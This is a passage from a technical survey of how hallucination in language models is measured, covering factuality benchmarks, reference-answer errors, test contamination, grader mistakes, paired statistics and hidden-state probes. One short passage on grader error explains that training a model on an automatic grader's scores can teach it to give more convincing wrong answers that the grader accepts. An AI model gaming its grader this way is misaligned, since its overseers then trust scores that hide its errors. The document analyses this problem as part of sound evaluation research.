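The average in the last column is hard to interpret because it combines rates of failed claims with rates of failed replies. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and errors occur independently, a reply with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, while one with 50 claims has about a 64% chance. The coding figures therefore penalise long replies in a way the others don't.

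### What web search fixed

Fan and colleagues also give separate failure rates for the two steps on research questions. With search, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a missing or misdescribed source fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share whose content the source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Checking only the citations would therefore suggest a 77% reduction in hallucinations, although the share of unsupported claims fell by only 30%.

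Opus improved more on content, from 83.9% to 29.5%. This may partly reflect the sources it chose. Opus cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the checker could open but the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been describing papers from their abstracts or from memory, and sources that were easier to read would have improved its score even if it read no more carefully.

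### Length, follow-up questions and obscure facts

Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims from each reply reduces the advantage of saying less. This sampling stops long replies from dominating a model's average, but a random sample still estimates precision, so the short reply in the earlier example would still score higher. Five claims drawn from it would include 4.5 true ones on average, compared with 3.75 for five drawn from the long reply.

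Counts of cited sources give better evidence on whether a model improves by saying less. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's failure rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting. Saying less was evidently not the reason, since the number of different sources it cited rose from 647 to 920. Opus's failure rate barely changed with more reasoning, from 46.2% at the low setting to 44.8% at the high one, although it cited 46% more sources.

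In the subjects that require citations, failure rates rose in later replies. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later, and Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own mistakes. That is plausible, but the follow-up questions may also be harder. In coding, the failure rate fell in later replies, apparently because users moved from building a whole program to fixing one function, so the questions also affect the rate. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by replacing the model's first reply with a corrected one and asking the same follow-up.

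To find out when models abstain, Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions. Some asked about artworks and papers that do not exist. Others used the same wording to ask about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model has seen just enough about an obscure paper to guess rather than abstain. A method that teaches a model to reject invented names could therefore do well on a test of such names without reducing hallucination about obscure real items, which is the more common problem.

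### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Many businesses use language models to answer questions about their own documents, and for them the relevant error is a statement that the documents don't support. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, tests for this error. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to use only the document. AI graders check whether the document supports everything in a reply. They first reject replies that don't properly address the request, because otherwise a model could pass by writing one supported but useless sentence.

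Google later made this test part of the FACTS suite, which also covers questions answered from memory, questions answered with web search and questions about images. Google's own model scored highest. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out the conflict of interest, but notes that the suite draws on outside data, keeps some questions private and accepts models from other developers.

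A model can do well on a document test while knowing very little, because the document supplies the facts. A program that copied the three most relevant sentences would make no unsupported statements, even with no knowledge of the subject. The test measures whether a model can find the right passage, restate it accurately and add nothing else. Knowledge can even hurt a model's result, because the model may add a true fact that the document doesn't mention, such as a drug's usual dose.

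Hallucination rates also depend on how difficult the documents are. Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and answering questions about documents, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarising documents. It replaced its original documents with a larger and much harder set to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates on the old and new sets can't be compared, so a lower rate is evidence of improvement only if both versions of a model summarised the same documents.

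Some tests include questions whose answers are not in the document. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, uses 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a figure that does not appear in a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided this 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% of the time. A model that always replied that the figure was missing would presumably score 100%, so a fair test of a new method would also include questions whose answers are in the document.

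### Developers' tests on realistic prompts

Public tests use questions that researchers wrote or selected. Developers can also test models on questions that people send to their chatbots, and they report some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's testing and risks.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader with web access. Aigazine gives these figures from the system card, all for the versions that reason before answering:

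| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Replies with at least one major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

These rates are far lower than those in HalluHard, mainly because most people ask about easier things and don't require a citation for each fact. Aigazine describes the improvement as roughly 30% to 40%, but in the table it ranges from 21% to 47%, depending on the older model and the row used. GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so GPT-5.2 looks better when compared with GPT-5.1 alone.

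OpenAI has reported results for later models on harder prompts. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. GPT-5.5 Instant also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations in which users had reported a factual error.

Conversations with known errors are a useful source of difficult questions, but testing on them can exaggerate progress. If two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated, the newer model will fail on about 10 of the 100 prompts that the older one failed. This looks like a 90% reduction in failures, although the models are equally reliable. The effect is smaller in practice because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. A developer can avoid it by choosing prompts at random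 or by using the failures of a third model that isn't part of the comparison.

The same caution applies to a larger improvement in October 2026. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cut the factual error rate on the company's internal tests from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort. OpenAI probably chose prompts that tend to cause errors, because the starting rate of 53.6% is far above the rates on ordinary prompts. If so, the rate in everyday use could be much lower than 16.7%, although Blake treats that figure as the lowest rate businesses should expect.

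OpenAI built one set of safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. It also advises against comparing scores across system cards, because its graders and datasets change. Readers should treat factuality scores with the same care and compare two models only when OpenAI ran both on the same version of the test.

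### How far the rankings agree

The same models can rank in opposite orders on short questions and in long conversations. In the first AA-Omniscience results, in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, under 30%, while GPT-5's was 81%. In HalluHard, Haiku averaged 79.5%, the third-worst of the 17 results, and GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 64.8%.

The likely reason is that AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate rewards abstaining, which Haiku did often. HalluHard asks for detailed answers with citations, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on their short questions than in open-ended replies. A method that teaches a model to abstain on short questions may therefore have little effect on a long reply, where the model would have to leave out a single doubtful detail. HalluHard scores seem more closely related to model size. Within the GPT-5 family,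 the average score falls from 85.1% for the smallest model to 75.9% and then 71.8% for the largest, and larger models usually know more facts.

Tests based on documents rank models differently again. In HalluHard without search, where lower scores are better, Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0%, against 80.1% for Kimi K2 and 77.1% for GLM-4.7. On HALC-Bench, where higher is better, newer versions of the other two models, Kimi K2.6 (94.6%) and GLM-5.1 (87.2%), beat the newer Opus. The rankings agree somewhat at the top. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on HALC-Bench when it worked as an agent, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists it with 65% accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience, within two points of the best score at the time.

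These comparisons are rough because model versions and reasoning settings differ between tests, but the models' ranking can change even within one test. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 when neither could search, but Opus 4.5 won by eight points when both could. To show that a method reduces hallucination in general, a developer should therefore test the same model before and after applying it on short questions, long replies and answers based on supplied documents, and repeat the long-reply tests with search turned on.

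## How far benchmark results can be trusted

Testing the same model before and after a change rules out many other explanations for a better score, but the score can still improve when the model states as many falsehoods as before. The reference answers may be wrong, the model may have seen the questions in training, the grader may misjudge replies, or the difference may be due to chance. Researchers have documented all of these problems, and each has a usual remedy, though some remedies cause new problems.

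### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

If a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, the grader will mark a correct reply as wrong. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025) looked for such errors in SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions, recording Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score as they went. The table combines some of their steps.

| Step | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
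| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source and drop near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Drop questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Drop questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
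| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The model was the same throughout, so every change in the score comes from the test. The near-duplicates included 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded. Of the 1,218 questions left after balancing, the team dropped 145, or 12%, because they were ambiguous or because sources disagreed about the answer. The share of such questions is probably lower in SimpleQA as a whole, because the team had favoured questions that models got wrong, and models are often marked wrong because the reference answer is bad.

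Accepting a range of values raised the score by almost two points on the same 1,073 questions. One question is exactly how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and a reply of 2,111,532 failed under the original grading rules. The new rules accept anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, which includes that reply but also a guess that is off by 100,000.

Errors in a test's reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and a model is marked wrong on all of those questions. If the grader marks 50% of the model's answers wrong overall, bad references account for a tenth of the apparent errors. If it marks only 10% wrong, they account for half, and a method that eliminated every false answer would lower the measured error rate only to 5%.

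Cleaning a test can also change which model looks better. On the original questions, Claude Sonnet 4 led o4-mini by 2.6 points, but on the cleaned set it trailed by 4.7. The main reason may be how the questions were selected, rather than better reference answers. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Only GPT-4o and two Claude models released soon after 3.7 Sonnet had statistically significant drops in score, so the selection may simply have favored questions on which those model families are weak.

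The usual remedy for wrong reference answers is to check them against several sources and correct or drop the bad ones. When two versions of a model are being compared, the people checking shouldn't know which version gave which answer. If they looked only at questions the new version failed, they would find only the errors that hurt it, and fixing those errors would raise its score even though the model hadn't changed.

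### Test questions in the training data

Public test questions tend to spread across the web, where developers collect much of their training data. A model that has seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without being more reliable on other questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this by writing about a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

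With factual questions, it is harder to say what counts as a leak. The test is meant to reward a model for having learned, say, an artist's birthday from an encyclopedia. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of questions whose answers must all appear in Wikipedia, so that the facts were probably in the models' training data. But if developers train on the test questions themselves, or on facts they picked because those facts are on the test, the score gives little evidence about whether the model knows any others.

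The timing of the leak also matters for a before-and-after comparison. If the questions leaked into the original model's training data, they inflate both scores, and the difference may still be roughly right. If they leaked into the data used for the new method, they inflate only the second score. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. If the new training data happen to include 100 of the 1,000 questions and the model memorises the answers, about 30 errors will disappear, and the method will seem to have cut errors by a tenth.

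Benchmark builders increasingly keep their questions private. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its Intelligence Index on tests with private questions or withheld answers. However, outsiders can't look for wrong reference answers to questions they can't see. Haas and colleagues could clean SimpleQA only because OpenAI had published it. Questions also stop being fully private when a tester sends them to a developer's servers. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of "double-blind" evaluations, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. These run in cryptographically secure environments, presumably to hide the questions from the developer and the model's internals from the tester. A simpler option for a small research group is to search its own training data for the test questions, or to write new questions after training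 has finished.

### Mistakes by the grader

Even with perfect questions, a grader sometimes marks a false answer correct or a true one wrong. To find hard cases, Haas and colleagues had a model grade each reply ten times, then read the replies whose grades varied most. In one case, the question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the reference answer is 200. A model replied that she could classify three per minute, or 180 per hour. Grades also varied for correct answers with extra information and for replies that hedged but stopped short of declining to answer.

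A short formula gives the effect of such mistakes on a score. Let *e* be the true error rate, meaning the share of answers that are false. Let *s* be the share of false answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags as false. Then

measured error rate = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose the grader catches 90% of false answers (*s* = 0.9) and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones (*f* = 0.05). If the true error rate is 30%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 30.5%. If a method lowers the true rate to 20%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22%, so a real fall of 10 points is measured as 8.5. As long as *s* and *f* stay the same, the measured change is (*s* − *f*) times the true change, or 0.85 times here, and it is in the right direction if the grader is better than chance.

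This no longer holds if the method changes how answers are written, because the grader's error rates may also change. The figures below are invented.

| | True error rate | *s* | *f* | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the method | 30% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 30.5% |
| Fewer errors, same style | 20% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Fewer errors, but longer answers that confuse the grader | 20% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 30% |
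| Same errors, but more convincing ones | 30% | 0.70 | 0.05 | 24.5% |

The method in the third row removed a third of all errors but appears to have had almost no effect, while the one in the last row removed none but appears to have cut errors by a fifth. The last case is more worrying because training a model on an automatic grader's scores could easily produce it. In that training, the model gets the same reward for a wrong answer that the grader marks correct as for a right answer.

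To correct for this, people can grade a random sample of answers from each version, without knowing which version wrote them, and estimate *s* and *f* separately for each. The true rate is then (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Checking 200 answers from each version, if about 140 in each are correct, is enough to distinguish an *f* of 5% from one of 15%, but not from one of 7%. Using the same grader for training and testing is a bad idea because any weakness in the grader that the model has learned to exploit will also raise its test score.

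### Where automatic metrics and people disagree

Some graders have flaws large enough to determine a benchmark's result. Many papers on detecting hallucinations have labelled answers with ROUGE, a measure designed for summaries that counts the words appearing in the same order in the reply and the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat anything under 0.3 as a hallucination.

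One SimpleQA question asks which famous drummer opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004, and the answer is Travis Barker. A model might reply, "The drummer who opened the restaurant in Norco in 2004 was Travis Barker." This contains both words of the reference answer, but they are only 2 of the reply's 13 words, so the score is about 0.27 and the true answer counts as a hallucination. The false answer "Travis Scott" shares one of its two words with the reference, so it scores 0.5 and passes.

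*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that this happens on a large scale. In one set of results from the open model Mistral-7B, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were accurate, which means that *f* in the formula is close to 1 for long answers. A method that only shortened a model's long answers would therefore seem to reduce hallucination.

The researchers also had three people judge 200 of Mistral's answers, and compared their judgments with the grades from ROUGE and from GPT-4o mini, a language model used as a grader. Both automatic graders flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's flags, compared with 74% of GPT-4o mini's. Both graders would probably do better on a random sample, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed.

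The choice of grader also changes how good a hallucination detector appears. One simple detector uses perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own words. On one set of Mistral's answers, its AUROC was 0.852 when ROUGE supplied the labels and 0.584 when GPT-4o mini did. *The Illusion of Progress* calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that figure divides the difference by the lower number, and the usual calculation gives 31%. Since guessing scores 0.5, neither percentage conveys how little was left, as the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over a coin toss. (Flawed test data can inflate detectors' scores as well, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue in *PARALLAX* (2026).)

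More sophisticated metrics have similar problems. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several of them with human labels on five collections of answers. Guessing would score about 0.5. The first three rows use a different measure of agreement from the last two, so small differences between those groups mean little.

| Metric | How it decides | Lowest | Highest | Average |
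|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval consistency | A model trained to check facts against a text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Knowledge-BertScore | Similarity in meaning to the source text | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Q² | Writes questions about the reply and compares answers with the source | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Critic | A classifier trained on dialogue | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | A language model asked to judge | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

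The range of a metric's scores across collections of dialogues matters more than the average. Critic scored 0.83 on one collection and 0.49 on another, so a researcher who tested it only on the first would not have foreseen the lower score. On two of the collections, UniEval and Knowledge-BertScore labelled every reply a hallucination. They still seemed to agree with better metrics there because most of the replies were hallucinations.

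Metrics differ in how they score abstentions, so a method that makes a model more cautious could look harmful or helpful depending on the metric. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which led to low scores on Knowledge-BertScore but high scores on Critic and GPT-4. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, so replacing a false answer with "I don't know" does not lower the hallucination rate it measures.

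These studies used graders that are now several generations old, and current models are surely better at grading. Still, the results are a good reason to grade with a language model instead of counting shared words. They are also a good reason to report how often the grader agrees with people on the kind of answers being tested, not just on someone else's dataset.

### Asking again

Most benchmarks test each question once, with one wording. Users word the same question differently and ask it on different days, and they may get different answers. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing* describes a study in which researchers at Washington State University asked ChatGPT to judge scientific claims. In 2025 it was right 80% of the time, but when they gave it the same prompt ten times, it was consistent on only about 73% of the claims.

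Two models can both score about 80% in a single run but differ in how consistently they answer each question. One might know 80 of 100 answers and get the same 20 wrong every time, while the other has an 80% chance of being right on every question. Over four runs, the first would be right every time on 80 questions and the second on only about 41. Asking the second model each question several times and keeping its most common answer would remove most of its errors, but this would not help the first.

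*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, tests whether models answer easy questions reliably. It has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group. On this stricter measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, and the weakest of the 18 models scored around 20%.

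This exam shows that a model can sometimes fail at a task it is able to do, which a single attempt per question would largely hide. However, it is not a test of hallucination. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, and Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had already failed.

Answers can also change from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers by hand. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 of the questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID. Many answers were reliable. Recurring faults included presenting old information as current and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot clearly failed to give a consistent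 answer. There are too few questions to support a precise error rate or a firm ranking of the chatbots, but the results show that a test run on one day can miss a fault that appears on another.

Results also depend on the model version and how testers access it. After an earlier trial by Full Fact (2026) found many errors, OpenAI and Google objected that it had tested older models, and had used the API instead of the public websites. Google added that its website answered correctly when the company retried the questions. That is a fair point about what users see, but a company's retest after publication isn't an independent check. Anyone comparing a model before and after a change should keep the version and settings the same, run both tests on the same days, and ask each question several times in several wordings.

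Like SimpleQA, *The FACTS Leaderboard* avoids questions whose answers go out of date. It allows only questions about permanent facts, such as the capital of France, or questions that name a date, such as who was US president in 1995. The reference answers stay correct for years, but the test leaves out the kind of question on which Full Fact found chatbots giving outdated answers. A good score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model is up to date.

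### How much could be chance

Suppose a method reduces the number of wrong answers on 1,000 questions from 300 to 270. A different 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given different numbers, so the reduction might be luck. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one such set of questions to another, and researchers usually want an effect of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously.

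If the two results came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020,

or 2 percentage points. The fall of 3 points is then about 1.5 standard errors. If the method did nothing, a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, would turn up about 14% of the time.

But both versions answered the same questions, and this calculation ignores that. Suppose 80 answers that were wrong before are no longer wrong, and 50 that were not wrong before are wrong now. On each of the other 870 questions, either both versions were wrong or neither was, so the paired test, known as McNemar's test, leaves those questions out. If the method had no effect, each of the 130 changes would be equally likely to be for the better or for the worse. The expected number of improvements would be 65, with a standard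 deviation of √130 / 2, or about 5.7. The actual number, 80, is about 2.6 standard deviations higher. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

The paired test is more powerful when the two versions mostly agree. If their errors were unrelated, about 219 answers would change from wrong to right and 189 from right to wrong, and the same fall of 30 errors would again be only about 1.5 standard errors. Readers can't tell which case applies if a paper reports only the two totals. A paper can show this with one extra line giving the number of answers fixed and the number newly broken.

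Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. SimpleQA's 119 questions on Colombian towns are not independent, because a model that improves on one has probably improved on many. Removing near-duplicates, as Haas and colleagues did, makes the statistics more reliable and the topics more varied. The claims within a long answer are not independent either, so researchers should use the whole answer as the unit of analysis rather than each claim.

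Trying many versions of a method also makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. If a team tests 20 versions that have no effect, and their results are independent, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will score two standard errors or more above the original model. The team should choose the best version on one set of questions and report its score on a different set.

### What a good result establishes

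Suppose a team avoids all these problems by checking the references, using new questions, having people audit the grader on both versions and repeating each question, and then finds a clear difference in a paired test. It has shown that the new version of the model, with this prompt, gives fewer false answers to these questions than the old version did. If the team drew the questions at random from a larger collection, such as the questions customers asked last month, the finding applies to that collection too. This may be all the evidence a company needs to decide whether to deploy the new version for those customers.

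The result doesn't show what caused the improvement. The new version may also have had more training, which might account for the whole gain. The team can test this by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training without the method's main component. If only the version with that component improves, the method caused the gain. Even then, the team doesn't know what the method changed inside the model. A model that abstains more on questions about obscure people may be responding to how little it can recall about them, or just to unusual names.

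The result also applies only to the kind of question tested. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers will also improve on long ones. The team could check whether a model has learned only to distrust unusual names by writing new questions about obscure people with common names, since such a model would go back to guessing. But each new test can rule out only an explanation that the team has already thought of.

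## Probes that read correctness from a model's hidden states

When graded answers can't show why a model abstains or makes a mistake, researchers can examine its hidden states, which are lists of numbers. If these differ between correct answers and hallucinations, a probe can learn the difference and predict which answers are wrong. Probes do this well on many datasets, often better than methods that use only the model's outputs, but their success reveals less about the model than one might expect.

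### How to build a probe

Researchers ask a model a few thousand questions and have a grader label each answer as correct or a hallucination. They also record the hidden state at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the answer. Recording hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so most studies use open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

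The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is a hallucination:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights were 1 and 0.5, and the constant was −0.5. The total would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which σ converts to a 73% probability of hallucination. Fitting the probe means finding the weights and constant that give high probabilities to the labelled hallucinations and low ones to the correct answers, without changing the language model.

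A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples, so researchers penalise large weights and test the probe on new questions. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) generate ten answers to each question and put all ten in either the training set or the test set. If a question's answers appeared in both sets, a probe could score well by memorising which questions the model tends to get wrong.

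Even on new questions, a probe can get a high AUROC when its scores depend on the question rather than the answer. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly nine times out of ten and a hard question once out of ten. A probe gives every answer to the hard question the same high hallucination score and every answer to the easy one the same low score. Its AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.90, counting ties as half. But within each question its AUROC is 0.5, because it can't separate the one wrong answer to the easy question, or the one correct answer to the hard question, from the other nine. Sharma and colleagues therefore report AUROC both overall and within questions.

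The labels also limit what a probe can learn. If a grader marks long answers wrong even when they are true, as ROUGE often did, the probe may learn to detect long answers.

### From supplied statements to the model's own answers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built an influential early probe. They made 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in facts from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34 instead of 1. They ran each sentence through a model and trained a small neural network to classify the sentence as true or false from the model's hidden state at the end of it. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not do well just by learning which statements about cities or animals tend to be true.

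The probe classified 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, using the best layer of each model. Guessing would get about 50%. When Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to judge the sentences, it got 54% right. They also trained the same kind of classifier on the states of BERT, an older and smaller language model, and it also got 54%. Evidently the wording alone didn't show which sentences were true, at least not in a form that BERT's states captured.

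This was a supplied-answer test, in which the model only reads statements someone else wrote. An own-answer test, in which the probe judges text the model generated, is closer to how people would use a probe. Azaria and Mitchell ran a small own-answer test on 245 sentences generated by OPT, and the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 depending on the layer.

A few months earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had looked for a similar signal without any labels. They gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For "Are cats mammals?", exactly one of the two versions is true. They therefore searched for a probe whose two probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version, add up to about 1 and are not both near 0.5. The search minimises

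(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before searching for the probe, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". Without this step, the probe could have achieved a low value just by detecting whether the last word was "Yes" or "No".

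The resulting probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Some questions were about the topic of a text or the tone of a review rather than facts. One model tended to imitate wrong answers placed at the start of the prompt, and its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when they were added. The probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 82%.

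However, other properties besides truth that belong to exactly one version in each pair, such as being the answer most people would give, would satisfy the formula equally well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly objects that the most prominent difference left after the subtraction may not be the model's knowledge.

### Where to read the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran own-answer tests on four open models and ten datasets, and found that how well a probe works depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best token to read is the last token of "Hartford", not the last token of the sentence. On trivia questions, reading the last token of the answer instead of the last token of the reply raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but only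 from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. In practice, another language model has to find the answer within each reply.

Orgad and colleagues also report that a model's states can indicate the right answer even when the model consistently gives a wrong one. They sampled many answers to the same question and used the probe to select the one most likely to be correct. On some questions, this selected a right answer that the model rarely gave. The result fits the finding of Calderon and colleagues that models often store facts they fail to recall. However, the probe can select only from answers the model has already produced, so the result doesn't show that the model could have retrieved the right answer reliably.

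A probe can also predict correctness before the answer begins. Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral from the last token of the question, higher than they got from the end of the reply. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) fit a probe at every layer at that token and average the probes' scores. Their method had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, although only one of the four benchmarks tested the models' own answers. Predicting this early could save the computation of writing a bad answer. But the prediction depends only on the question, so every possible answer to that question gets the same score.

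### The difference between two averages

The simplest probe needs no fitting. Researchers average the hidden states of correct answers and of hallucinations separately, then subtract the correct-answer average from the hallucination average. The result is a direction from correct answers towards hallucinations, and the probe scores a new answer by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

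The table shows four made-up examples of answers, each with a hidden state of two numbers. The first number is higher for hallucinations, but it also rises with a factor unrelated to correctness. The second number measures only that factor.

| | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hallucination C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
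| Hallucination D | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The averages are (2.5, 2.5) for the correct answers and (3.5, 2.5) for the hallucinations, so the difference is (1, 0) and the simple probe uses only the first number. It ranks C, a hallucination, below B, a correct answer, so its AUROC is 0.75. A logistic regression can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which separates the two groups perfectly.

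Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found much the same pattern in real models. In a supplied-answer test, they fed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the true and false answers from three datasets. The difference between averages alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gave 0.952. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, came within 0.002 of the logistic regression in every case. A method that estimates how the numbers vary together reached 0.920, so most of the gain from 0.834 to 0.952 seems to come from corrections like the subtraction in the table.

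When Lee and colleagues removed the direction from the hidden states and fitted a new probe to what was left, the AUROC fell to 0.499. This drop follows from the algebra, so it does not confirm, as they claim, that the direction is necessary for detection. Removing the difference between the averages makes the averages equal, and a logistic regression fitted to two groups with equal averages gives every number a weight of zero. In the table, removing the first number leaves 1 and 4 for both the correct answers and the hallucinations. The same would happen if the labels recorded whether each answer contained a comma. The evidence comes from the scores of 0.834 and 0.952, which the algebra does not guarantee.

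The direction also differed between datasets. Lee and colleagues compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine averaged about 0.12 between datasets, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different subjects. They suggest that different kinds of hallucination leave different traces. This is plausible, since TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions while FaithDial, another of the datasets, contains replies that stray from a supplied text. But the datasets also differ in how people or models wrote the false answers, which could explain the low cosine. In a small pilot, a direction derived from supplied answers did no better than guessing on answers that the model had written itself.

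### Flagging invented names in long answers

A single score for a whole biography isn't much use if most of the biography is true. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. They focused on details such as names, dates, places and citations because these occupy specific tokens, whereas a claim may span a whole sentence.

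Researchers had models write long answers to thousands of prompts, then used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to find and check each detail. Details that Claude could not verify were labelled as hallucinations. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with 904 errors planted in text from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

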